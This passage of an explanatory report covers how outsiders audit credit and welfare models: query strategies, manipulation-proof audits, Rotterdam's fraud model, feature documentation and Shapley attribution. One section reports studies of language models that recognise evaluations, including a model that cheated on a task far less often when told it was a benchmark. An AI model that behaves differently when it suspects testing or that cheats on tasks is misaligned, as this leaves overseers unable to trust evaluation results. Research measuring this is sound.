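
### What explanations add to queries

The same method, changing one feature and holding the rest constant, can test whether a model uses a feature at all. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calls a feature sensitive if at least one pair of inputs differs only in that feature and gets different decisions. An auditor can look for such a pair by testing random ones. If one pair in 1,000 gets different decisions, testing about 3,000 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding one.

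The search can be far shorter if the developer supplies an explanation with each decision. One kind of explanation is a counterfactual, the most similar input that would get the opposite decision. Suppose a linear model approves anyone for whom 2 × savings + income is at least 10, in suitable units, and ignores the postcode. An applicant with savings of 2 and an income of 1 scores 5, and the nearest approved applicant has savings of 4, an income of 2 and the same postcode. The differences of 2, 1 and 0 match the model's weights.

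Yadav and colleagues prove that a single query with a counterfactual is enough to tell whether any linear model uses a given feature. This works because the shortest path to the line between approval and refusal is at a right angle to it, and the model's weights give that direction. The same query also reveals the relative size of all the other weights, which a developer may regard as a trade secret.

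Another kind of explanation, called an anchor, describes a range of similar inputs that get the same decision. For example, an anchor might be that the lender refuses everyone with an income between 20,000 and 25,000 and more than two missed payments. In the worst case, an anchor reveals no more than the decision itself. In an experiment on US census data, though, typical anchors cut the number of queries needed to learn a linear model by more than half.

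For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path of tests that led to the decision. If the feature in question is on the path, the search is over. If not, the auditor changes one of the values that the path tested, which leads into a different branch, and tries again. In the worst case the auditor has to explore the whole tree, but Yadav and colleagues needed far fewer queries on average:

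| Data and feature | Depth of tree | Nodes in the tree | Nodes that test the feature | Queries with paths | Queries at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 9 | 188 | 3 | 11 | 248 |
| Credit default, sex | 9 | 234 | 3 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, sex | 15 | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 15 | 4,196 | 57 | 2 | 9 |

If sex appears on a path, the tree uses it. To learn how much it matters, an auditor would still have to measure how often it changes a decision.

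These results cover linear models and single trees, whose explanations are fairly easy to produce. Finding a counterfactual is a version of the smallest-change problem, which is NP-complete for tree ensembles. The lender with 500 trees may therefore have no quick way to produce the explanations that would make its model easy to audit.

The auditor also has to be able to trust the developer's answers. If the developer answers every query using a model other than the one it deploys, no query will reveal the substitution. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold the model. If the decisions are genuine but the explanations may be false, the auditor can test a counterfactual explanation by submitting the altered input to see whether the decision changes, then look for a closer input that also reverses it.

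Checking an anchor can take more queries than the anchor saves. By Hoeffding's inequality, an auditor needs about 18,000 queries to confirm, to within one percentage point, that inputs in the anchor's range get the same decision as often as the developer claims. Without any explanations, an auditor who tests about 300 random pairs has a 95% chance of detecting a feature that changes one decision in 100. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend doing without anchors when the developer is likely to lie.

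### When the developer can change the model afterwards

A developer can also answer every query truthfully and then replace the model after the audit. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) study what an audit can still guarantee in that case. They assume that the new model must give the same answers as the old one on every input the auditor tried, since the auditor could otherwise repeat a query and notice the change. They also assume that the auditor knows the class of models the developer uses, such as linear models or decision trees up to a certain depth.

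If H is this class, h is the audited model and S is the set of inputs that the auditor submitted, the company can switch to any model in

H(h, S) = {h′ in H : h′(x) = h(x) for every x in S}

Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate of the gap is close enough for every model in this set, not only the one the company showed.

An ordinary random sample may fail this test. Suppose a lender refuses all women, and 800 men could apply for a loan. An auditor submits data for 400 of the men, and the lender approves 30% of them, so the estimated gap is 30 percentage points. If the class is flexible enough, the lender can later refuse or approve all of the other 400 men without contradicting its earlier answers. The true gap could then be anywhere from 15 to 65 points.

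When the class of possible models is less flexible, the models that fit the auditor's answers can differ less. If the model only compares income with a cut-off, the auditor can submit an income in the middle of the possible range, see which half contains the cut-off, and repeat with that half. Ten queries narrow the range by a factor of about 1,000, and every model that fits the answers then makes nearly the same decisions. For linear models with d features, under favourable conditions, the number of queries grows in proportion to d × ln(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. With random sampling, even an ordinary estimate requires a number of queries that grows with 1/ε².

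Random sampling is also manipulation-proof if the class is small enough. Any replacement model that fits the answers has the same gap on the sample as the original, so the auditor needs a sample that gives roughly the right gap for every model in the class at once. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of ln(80 × |H|) / 0.00125 people per group, where |H| is the number of models in the class. For a million models, that is about 14,600 people, which is still practical. For a class that can produce every possible pattern of approvals among 100,000 applicants, it is over 55 million, far more than the number of applicants.

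Yan and Zhang also describe the best possible strategy for choosing queries one at a time. The auditor picks the query that leaves the least work in the worst case, and stops when all the remaining models have nearly the same gap. But finding that query takes too much computation to be practical, so they offer a faster method that uses somewhat more queries and requires training many models.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that choosing the queries cleverly doesn't help at all if the class can fit any labelling of the inputs, meaning any pattern of approvals and refusals. The range of gaps that the company could move to after the audit is then

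2 − (share of group A that the auditor queried + share of group B that the auditor queried)

The widest possible range here is 2, from a gap of −1, when the model approves only group B, to a gap of +1, when it approves only group A.

Suppose each group has 500 people, and the auditor queries 50 from each and sees 25 approvals in both. The company could later approve everyone else in group A and refuse everyone else in group B. The approval rates would then be 95% and 5%, a gap of 90 points. It could also do the reverse, for a gap of −90 points. The possible gaps therefore span 180 points, or 1.8 in the formula. It makes no difference which 50 people the auditor queries, because when a model can fit any labelling, its answers about some people don't show how it will treat others. Only the number of people queried in each group matters, and the auditor can choose those numbers when sampling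 at random. To be sure of the later gap to within five points either way, the auditor would have to query 95% of both groups.

The same result applies to an auditor who has no idea which class the company uses, since that auditor can't rule out any labelling. Random sampling can still measure the model as it is on the day of the audit. The formula describes what the audit can't exclude rather than what is likely, since few lenders would want a model that sorts the remaining applicants by group alone. Godinot and colleagues extend the result to models that can match any audit set of up to a certain size and follow some other rule almost everywhere else. They argue that large models come close to this, because such models can fit even random labels in their training data and still predict well on new cases.

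They tested the idea on data about 395 students, 6,172 defendants and 22,268 people in a US income survey. They compared linear models, simple neural networks, decision trees and boosted trees, using 500 settings in total. For each setting they measured capacity, a model class's ability to fit arbitrary labels. If people are labelled by coin toss, capacity can be pictured as the share of labels that the best-fitting model in the class gets right, minus the share it gets wrong. A class that can fit any labels scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. They then audited a random tenth of each dataset and calculated how far the gap could move afterwards.

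The possible movement grew with capacity on all three datasets. On the income and student data, it reached almost 2 for the highest-capacity classes, about what the theorem predicts. On the defendants' data, no class had a capacity above 0.2, and the effect was smaller.

However, the settings that predicted best on new cases mostly had fairly low capacity. On the income and defendants' data, the company could change the gap almost not at all with these settings. So a tree ensemble that a lender has tuned only for accuracy may be easy to audit in this sense, despite its 32,000 numbers. But a lender that wanted more freedom to change the gap could choose different settings. Switching from the most accurate settings to the ones that were hardest to audit reduced accuracy by less than 1%, except for trees and linear models on the small student dataset.

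A regulator could respond by limiting the capacity of the models companies may submit. Yadav and colleagues' audits of linear models and trees are also manipulation-proof, because the explanations reveal enough about the model. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need either more than black-box access or certificates from the company that take little computation to verify, such as a cryptographic proof of how it trained the model. Researchers are still trying to solve the problem with queries alone, for example in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) and *Fairness Auditing* (2026).

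### Models that recognise tests

A credit model gives an applicant the same score no matter who submits the data. A large language model, however, may respond differently if something in its input suggests that it is being tested, even when nobody has altered the model or its answers.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

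A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic has used tools that read the model's internal activations to look for cases where the suspicion influenced a choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company found such cases in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

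A small experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but only 7% when an added sentence described the task as part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

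Models can also behave worse in tests than in ordinary use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. In both settings, the models had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did. True and false descriptions of that purpose moved the results in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps also most often voiced a wrong guess about the purpose of the test.

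An auditor therefore can't correct a test result by assuming that the test makes the model look safer than it is. Extra queries don't help either, because they only measure more precisely how the model behaves when the queries look like a test. Hsu and Arnesen could measure the difference because OpenAI has records of how its models behave in real use, which an outsider who can only send queries lacks.

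## Why do developers know what the input features mean when outsiders do not?

An auditor who queries a credit model can change the value in one column and see how the score changes. But the auditor also has to know what the column records to say what the result means for borrowers. Developers usually know because they built the column from other data, and the finished table contains little information about how they did it.

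### How a bank record becomes −0.43

The column util_6m_adj holds an applicant's average use of their credit limit over six months. Suppose an applicant has one card with a limit of 2,000, and the lender has the month-end balances for January to June, except March.

| Step | What the developer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Takes the six balances | 500, 700, missing, 600, 400, 700 |
| Combine | Divides each by the limit | 25%, 35%, missing, 30%, 20%, 35% |
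| Fill the gap | Copies February's value into March | 25%, 35%, 35%, 30%, 20%, 35% |
| Aggregate | Averages the six months | 30% |
| Standardise | Subtracts the average for all applicants, 42%, and divides by the standard deviation, 28 points | −0.43 |

The standard deviation measures how far applicants typically are from the average, and this applicant is a little under half a standard deviation below the average. Standardising puts all the columns on a similar scale, which helps some kinds of model. Decision trees don't need it, but this lender prepares a single table for all the models it tries.

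Categories need a different step because many models accept only numbers. Suppose the application form records housing as R for renting, O for owning or P for living with parents. One-hot encoding replaces this field with three columns, one per code, and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the other two. If the developer names the columns housing_1, housing_2 and housing_3, a tenant might appear as 0, 1, 0.

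An outsider who opens the finished table sees the name util_6m_adj and the number −0.43. The developer knows what "adj" stands for. The developer also knows that the balances are from the end of the month, so someone who pays off the card in full a few days later can look like someone in debt. The developer may even know why March is missing, for example because a card company sent its data late.

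Such details change the number. With the same average and standard deviation, leaving March out would give −0.46, filling the gap with the average for all applicants would give −0.39, and filling it with zero would give −0.64. An outsider who learns the average and the standard deviation can convert −0.43 back to 30%, but can't tell from that that one of the six months was a guess.

An auditor who changes one-hot columns one at a time can get misleading results. If the auditor sets housing_1 to 1 for the tenant and leaves the other columns unchanged, the record describes a person who both rents a home and owns it. The model will still return a score, but that score does not show how the model treats real applicants.

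### Simple models with unreadable features

The child-welfare model that Zytek and colleagues worked with was a lasso, a linear regression that drops weak features by setting their weights to zero. Social workers had trouble with features like "role of child is sibling is FALSE", and better wording solved part of the problem. They preferred "the child has no siblings", and found "gender: male" easier than the one-hot version, "gender is male: true".

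Other features had clear meanings, but their effects on the risk score were hard to explain. The model lowered the score if both parents' dates of birth were missing, and one expert could not imagine how that would protect a child. Perhaps the agency had less complete records for families it had rarely dealt with. Someone who knew how staff filled in the records could check this, but nobody could work it out from the feature's weight alone.

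Zytek and colleagues found similar problems in four other fields. Six clinicians, with an average of 17.5 years' experience, used models that predicted complications after heart surgery. They often found a patient's full pulse recording more useful than the average the model received. Security analysts looking for infected computers wanted the log of internet domains a machine had tried to contact rather than a measure of how random those domains looked. Satellite engineers needed to know which values were real measurements and which someone had filled in. In online education, a feature described as "test grade over time" could mean the slope of a student's grades or the gap between the latest grade and the average.

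The last example would fail a strict test from Zytek and colleagues, who call a feature "simulatable" if the user has enough information to recompute it from the raw data. Their term "readable" is much weaker and only requires words or codes that the user recognises. A column called x12 is not even readable.

Switching to a simpler model helps an auditor less when the auditor doesn't know what the features mean. Rudin's three rules for predicting arrests are easy to follow partly because everyone knows what age and prior offences are. If the third rule were "x12 is above 0.8", the logic would be just as simple, but a defendant wouldn't know what x12 stood for.

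Researchers have only recently tried to measure how well people understand features. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features and found only one that had measured this with users. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire tested on 1,440 people, who rated features from lending, hiring and medicine. It covers whether people know what a feature means, how it is measured, and why it would matter for the prediction. If a bank cites an applicant's "income" and "character" as reasons for refusing a loan, for example, the applicant can easily understand "income" but not "character". The scale measures how well people feel they understand a feature, and they may overestimate this.

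In a follow-up study, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) used these ratings to choose features for models that predicted which customers would leave a telecoms company and which patients smoked. One version of each model used the five most informative features. The other started with the eight or nine most informative and used the five that people found easiest to understand. In the medical data, the second version used age and weight in place of two blood test results.

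The two versions differed in accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. When 60 people saw explanations from both versions side by side, they chose the one with the easier features about 62% of the time for the telecoms data and 67% for the medical data. A separate group rated the explanations one at a time, and the difference in their ratings was not statistically significant.

So a developer who wants only five features can apparently choose readable ones and lose almost no accuracy. Cutting the number to five lowered accuracy more, at least for the medical data. An untuned model with all 24 features reached 83% accuracy, almost eight points more than either five-feature version. A developer who cares mainly about accuracy still has a reason to keep the obscure columns.

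### Who knows what inside a company

Developers often have to ask other people what a variable means. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies. One data scientist in finance described going through the data dictionary, which defines each variable, with business staff at the start of a project to learn which variables they thought applicable. Others worked with "model breakers", the paper's term for people who know the field well enough to notice when a model is wrong. These include doctors, business analysts, product managers, and auditors who check that the model is legal.

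In heavily regulated industries, some developers and auditors write a "model white paper" together before the model exists. It explains what each feature means, how the developers engineered it, and why using it does not risk breaking the law. An external auditor would want almost exactly this document. But these companies used it to win the trust of their own compliance and risk staff, who could also ask the developers about anything unclear.

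Explanations of individual decisions mostly stayed inside companies too. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, spoke to roughly 50 people from about 30 organisations. The most common users of explanation methods were machine learning engineers debugging their own models. Few organisations showed explanations to the people affected. Most treated domain experts' judgment as the standard for whether an explanation was right, and some had an expert check each explanation before anyone else saw it. A ranking of features is much more useful to engineers who know what the columns mean than to outsiders who don't.

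Those interviews predate chatbots and the current wave of regulation, but newer studies describe a similar situation. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), also based on interviews, found that business staff often could not follow the charts data scientists use to explain a model. One data scientist had built a "translation layer" by hand, sorting the relationships in the charts into linear, inverse and complex. Another used a language model to put the results into plainer words. A language model can improve the phrasing, but it can't add that someone filled in March unless a developer has written that down.

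Often nobody has written down the assumptions behind a feature. For example, a developer who fills a gap in an applicant's borrowing record with the previous month's value assumes that the borrowing did not change. Practitioners interviewed for *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025) said that technical knowledge in their organisations was very isolated, and that people forgot assumptions they had not written down when they first noticed them. Teams also rarely updated their documentation after acting on an assumption.

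*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. It reports growing awareness of responsible AI, which includes work on fairness and transparency, but practitioners often lack the expertise, training and organisational support to do it well. Most of the evidence is what people said about their own work. Of the studies, 106 used interviews, three observed people at work through contextual inquiry and two ran controlled experiments. Self-reports can show that practitioners complain about lost knowledge, but not how much knowledge companies lose.

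### Rotterdam's 315 variables

Journalists got an unusually close look at another organisation's features in Rotterdam. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a machine learning model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for fraud risk, and it investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how the newsroom sent over 100 freedom of information requests across a dozen countries to obtain such systems. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code.

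The model was much like the hypothetical lender's, with 315 input variables and 500 boosted trees. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city first handed over the source code, a list of the variables and their importance, its performance evaluations and its handbook for data scientists. Over the following year it added documents describing the variables and, after long negotiations, the trained model. It refused to share the training data, citing privacy, and sent a chart of each variable's distribution instead. But the city had mistakenly included the actual records, without names or postcodes, in the file with the charts.

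With all this, the journalists could find out things that they could not have learned from the column names. Caseworkers had fields for general comments about a person. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a reprint of the article that Lighthouse Reports published with WIRED, explains that the system turned any comment into a 1 and a blank field into a 0. A note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as a note saying the opposite.

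The journalists also found more than 130 dependencies between variables in the source code and the data. For instance, if the column for being a parent was true, the number of children had to be at least one. The city had one-hot encoded the district where a person lived, which produced nine columns that only made sense together. The journalists wrote these rules into their tests so that dependent columns changed together. An auditor with only the model file would have had to guess the rules, and would probably have tested many hypothetical people who could not exist. Even with the rules, some of the journalists' hypothetical people were unusual, such as parents over 60 with young children.

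Because the journalists knew what the columns meant, they could also test related ones as a group. About 20 variables concerned language, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. The journalists made one copy of the data in which everybody spoke poor Dutch and another in which everybody spoke it well, and the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people in the first. If they had tested 20 columns with meaningless names one by one, they could have missed an effect this large, since each column might change the score only slightly.

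But even with this much access, the journalists did not know what some columns meant. One variable recorded the language a person spoke, using numerical codes for 265 languages. About half the people in the data had the code 0. When the journalists asked what it meant, the city said it did not know. People with that code were overrepresented in the high-risk group, so the model was treating them differently based on a value the city could not explain.

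Some labels were also hard to understand after translation. *rotterdam risk scores*, written by the maker of a public website that runs the model, explains that the site presents all 315 fields in English, but one is still called "PLA HIST PLA Category Objective 11". The maker attributes this to terms that are difficult to translate and to "general bureaucratic impenetrability".

The journalists could not tell whether the people the model flagged had broken the rules more often than others, because the city refused to release the results of past investigations for each person. The missing information was about outcomes rather than what the inputs meant. After four changes to the selection of variables, Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021 and began work on a replacement that it said would be easy to explain. Kersing's (2026) doctoral thesis on data-driven welfare in Rotterdam still describes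 transparency there as elusive.

### Is it only the developers who know?

The code 0 shows that developers can lose track of a feature's meaning, or never learn it. The consulting firm Accenture built Rotterdam's model and the city took over its development in 2018, so the officials who answered the journalists' questions were responsible for a system that another organisation had designed. The code may also have come from an older city database, in which case Accenture's engineers may not have known what it meant either. They could train the model without knowing, because a training algorithm can use a column of numbers that nobody understands.

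Any organisation that buys a model or hires new staff can end up in the same position. *tl;dr* (2024), an essay about software engineering, argues that many design decisions exist only in engineers' heads, are hard to recover from the code, and are lost when those engineers leave. The essay does not measure how often this happens. Feature engineering seems especially prone to it. The code for util_6m_adj would show that the developer copied February's value into March, but not whether this was a considered choice or a quick fix.

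People who have never seen the model understand some of its features best. Of Rotterdam's 315 variables, 54 came from caseworkers' subjective assessments, including judgments of a person's ability to convince and influence others. A caseworker would know far better than an engineer how colleagues make such judgments and how much they are likely to disagree. But the manual for caseworkers did not mention that their notes fed the risk score, or that the system would treat praise and criticism alike. An auditor would have had to ask caseworkers about the content of the notes and developers about how the system used them.

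Domain experts also catch mistakes that developers miss. A data scientist in healthcare told Hong and colleagues that meetings with other staff sometimes revealed features that the team had coded incorrectly. An engineer might consider antibiotic orders, an input to the first version of Epic's sepsis model, a useful predictor, but a doctor would probably see the problem with them.

The people who record the data, the people who transform it and the people who work with the result each know part of what a feature means, so it is an exaggeration to say that only the developers understand the features. But developers are usually the only ones who know the transformations, and unlike an external auditor, they can easily ask the other groups about the rest.

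### Datasheets, model cards and feature dictionaries

The obvious remedy is for developers to write down what they know. There are established formats for this, but they cover different things.

| Document | What it describes | What an auditor might learn about util_6m_adj |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset: who collected it and why, what it contains, its known gaps, what it is suitable for | The balances come from card companies, some of which report late |
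| Model card | A model: a general description, its intended use, how well it performs | Probably nothing, though the card would give the error rate of the model that uses the column |
| Feature dictionary | Each column: its definition, unit and source, the meaning of any codes, the treatment of missing values | It is the six-month average of month-end balance divided by limit, and gaps take the previous month's value |

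Of the three documents, the feature dictionary would have explained Rotterdam's code 0, if someone had written the entry while somebody still knew what the code meant. But most research on how well developers fill in these documents concerns model cards, because thousands of them are public. They are the default form of documentation on Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 378 model cards and 321 dataset cards there, after an earlier analysis had looked at only 50 model cards.

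*Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) describes a study that compared model cards with the template their inventors proposed and found that most cover some parts of it much better than others. The paper also cites interviews with 45 practitioners from 28 organisations, who named documentation as one of the biggest challenges in putting machine learning into use. Deng and colleagues find that companies increasingly adopt documentation and similar tools, but these are often poorly suited to particular products and fields.

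Public model cards are only indirect evidence of how credit or welfare models are documented. Developers write the cards for strangers who may want to reuse a model, and have some incentive to make the model look attractive. A bank writes its feature dictionary for its own staff, and outsiders seldom see it. The dictionary could be better than the typical model card, since banks have to satisfy their own auditors, or it could be years out of date.

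Companies sometimes obscure the features on purpose, as in the American Express credit data. In their review, Zytek and colleagues found two papers arguing that uninterpretable features may be preferable where privacy matters. A feature dictionary can also be commercially sensitive, because competitors could learn from it which combinations of data a lender has found useful.

An auditor who receives a dictionary can test it by recomputing a simulatable feature from the raw records. For example, the auditor should be able to recompute −0.43 from the definition of util_6m_adj, the applicant's six balances and the two figures for standardising. If the finished table has −0.46 instead, the dictionary is wrong, and the developer probably left March out rather than copying February. Repeating this for a few hundred applicants would catch most errors of this kind. But the auditor needs the raw records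 as well as the finished table, and Rotterdam was unwilling to release even the table.

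## Do developers know which input features drive a model's judgments?

A developer who built all 300 input columns of a credit model with 500 decision trees can explain what each column records, but a training algorithm determined how the trees use them. Developers usually use attribution methods to find out which columns matter. Many popular methods use Shapley values, and their results depend on a technical choice that is easy to overlook.

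### How Shapley values divide the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In a model, the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between one applicant's output and the average output. Imagine learning the applicant's features one at a time. Before learning any, the best guess is the average. Each feature then moves the guess up or down, and the last one brings it to the model's actual output. How far a feature moves the guess depends on what came before it, so the Shapley value is an average over every possible order:

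φᵢ = (1 / n!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum covers all n! orders of them. For each order, S is the set of features that come before feature i, and v(S) is the expected output given only the features in S.

For a linear model, a common version of this formula reduces to the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*). In the lender's simple model, missed payments have a weight of 0.7. If the average applicant has 0.5 missed payments, the feature's credit for someone with two is 0.7 × (2 − 0.5) = 1.05, so missed payments raise that person's log odds of default by 1.05 relative to the average. For someone with none, the credit is −0.35.

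For other models, v(S) is harder to define, because a model can't run with some of its inputs missing. The *interventional* convention fills in the missing values from randomly chosen applicants, while the *conditional* convention uses only applicants who match the known features.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare the two on a very small model, f(x) = x1, which ignores its second input, x2. Both inputs are 0 or 1, equally often, and x2 always equals x1, so the average output is 0.5. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, so there is a difference of 0.5 from the average to divide.

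| What one knows | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The conventions differ only when only x2 is known. In the data, x1 is always 1 when x2 is 1, so the conditional expectation is 1. The interventional convention draws x1 at random whatever the value of x2, so the expectation stays at 0.5.

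Two features can come in two orders. Under the interventional convention, x1 adds 0.5 in both orders and x2 adds nothing, so x1 gets a credit of 0.5 and x2 gets 0. Under the conditional convention, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25 on average.

### Which convention an auditor needs

Interventional credits describe how the model's output would change if someone changed an input's value, while conditional credits describe how much one's expectation of the output would change on learning that value. Janzing and colleagues accept only interventional credits as a measure of relevance, because x2 has no effect on their model's output. Chen and colleagues think each kind is right for some purposes.

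In one test, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Lending Club loans and ranked each applicant's features under both conventions. They then replaced up to ten features with their average values, starting at the top of each ranking. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the conditional ranking also credited features that were merely correlated with those the model used. Someone who wants to know what to change to get a loan therefore needs the interventional ranking.

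An auditor looking for a proxy has a different problem. Suppose x1 records whether an applicant lives in a certain district, x2 records whether they belong to an ethnic minority, and the two always coincide. The model uses only the district. The interventional credit for ethnicity is 0, and would be 0 however closely the district tracked ethnicity. The conditional credit of 0.25 reflects the link, but doesn't show whether the model uses ethnicity or only the district. A lender could truthfully report the zero, and an auditor who didn't know the convention might conclude that ethnicity makes no difference to who gets a loan.

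Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input, but it still got conditional credit because it correlates with the inputs.

Both conventions have weaknesses that matter in an audit. Conditional credits depend on which columns the analyst includes. With ten identical copies of x1, each would get a credit of 0.05, so one strong influence would look like ten weak ones. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, warn that for this reason two fairness audits of the same function could produce different numbers.

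Interventional credits require running the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, such as a minority applicant from outside the district. A dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers built models that discriminated against realistic applicants but behaved differently on the artificial ones that the attribution software generated, so the resulting credits made the models look fair.

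An auditor can't always tell from a program's name which convention it follows. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the conditional and interventional conventions as by far the most common in practice, and both go by several names. According to Kumar and colleagues, the designers of the widely used KernelSHAP defined it with the conditional convention, but it computes interventional credits. A conditional version of TreeSHAP, a program for tree ensembles, can't give credit to a variable that the trees don't use. It would therefore miss the link to ethnicity in a lender's 500 trees if ethnicity was not among the inputs.

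Researchers still disagree about which convention is better. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which proposes a checklist for reporting such analyses, calls the definition of v(S) "often the most consequential modelling choice". It contrasts the view of Janzing and colleagues with that of risk-management researchers, who object that interventional credits can be implausibly large for highly correlated features. It also describes a compromise that restricts the interventional calculation to realistic combinations.

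### Measuring influence through proxies

*Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for finding influence that passes through proxies. Its main example is redlining, in which lenders left race out of their decisions but used zip codes, which are closely linked to race in a segregated city. Deleting the race column from such a model's data would not change its decisions, because race influences them through the zip code.

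Their method treats a dataset as containing no information about a feature if nobody can predict that feature from the other columns. The auditor changes the other columns as little as possible until they can no longer be used to predict the feature, then runs the model on the altered data. The drop in accuracy measures the feature's total influence, including its influence through proxies. The auditor needs only a suitable dataset and the ability to query the model, and doesn't have to retrain it.

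For example, suppose the median income is 30,000 in group A and 50,000 in group B. The method changes the median earner's income to 40,000 in both groups, and likewise gives the two groups a shared income at each of the other ranks. Both groups then have the same spread of incomes, so income can't be used to predict group membership. The order within each group stays the same, so the model can still distinguish high earners from low earners.

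In a test on artificial data, feature A was the row number, B was twice A, and C was the negative of A. A decision tree predicted the outcome perfectly using A alone. An earlier method, which shuffles columns at random, correctly found that the tree used only A. With the new method, accuracy fell to 50% when A was tested and to 53% when either B or C was tested.

Adler and colleagues also used US census data on 48,842 people, which records education both in words and as a number. When the shuffling method was applied to one version, 98% of a decision tree's predictions stayed the same, compared with 92% for the other. With Adler and colleagues' own method, 65% stayed the same for both, as one would expect when both versions contain the same information.

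The method has limits. It alters one column at a time, so several columns together might still reveal the feature. Adler and colleagues therefore can't guarantee that they have removed all its influence. When they tested a poor model of German credit data, the ranking of features was close to arbitrary until they measured changes in the model's predictions instead of its accuracy. The auditor also needs to know who belongs to which group, as when measuring an approval gap. A large indirect influence doesn't prove discrimination, because a model that relies on income will show one wherever incomes differ between groups.

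### Conflicting explanations

Developers often try several attribution methods on the same prediction and get different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies who used such methods in their work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

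The interviewees cared less about the exact credit each feature received than about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether they raised or lowered the output. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures of how well two explanations agree. Four compare the top features: the share that appear in both explanations, and the shares that also have the same rank, the same sign, or the same rank and sign. The other two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features.

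Suppose one explanation of a loan refusal lists missed payments (+), income (−) and account age (−), and another lists missed payments (+), account age (+) and recent applications (+). They share two of their three features. Missed payments has the same rank and sign in both lists, but account age differs in rank and sign.

The researchers compared six methods on data about defendants, borrowers, news articles and photographs. Two of the methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, alter the input many times and fit a simple model to the results. The other four use gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as each input changes. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For news articles, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than one in ten of the top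 words.

For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which worked with large patches of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Two gradient methods that worked with single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Disagreement was about as strong for the neural networks as for logistic regression, or stronger, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that it may grow with a model's complexity. But methods can also disagree about a simple model without either being wrong. For the lender's linear model, the gradient for missed payments is their weight, 0.7, for everyone. The Shapley value for someone with no missed payments is −0.35, because that person's record is better than average. The signs differ because the gradient measures how the model's output changes as missed payments increase, while the Shapley value measures how this person's number of missed payments shifts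 the output compared with an average number.

Few practitioners seem to settle such conflicts by asking which question they need answered. In a second study, 14 participants who had met disagreements at work described how they dealt with them. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite algorithm, five had no method, and two suggested measuring how faithfully each explanation matched the model.

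### When attribution is no better than guessing

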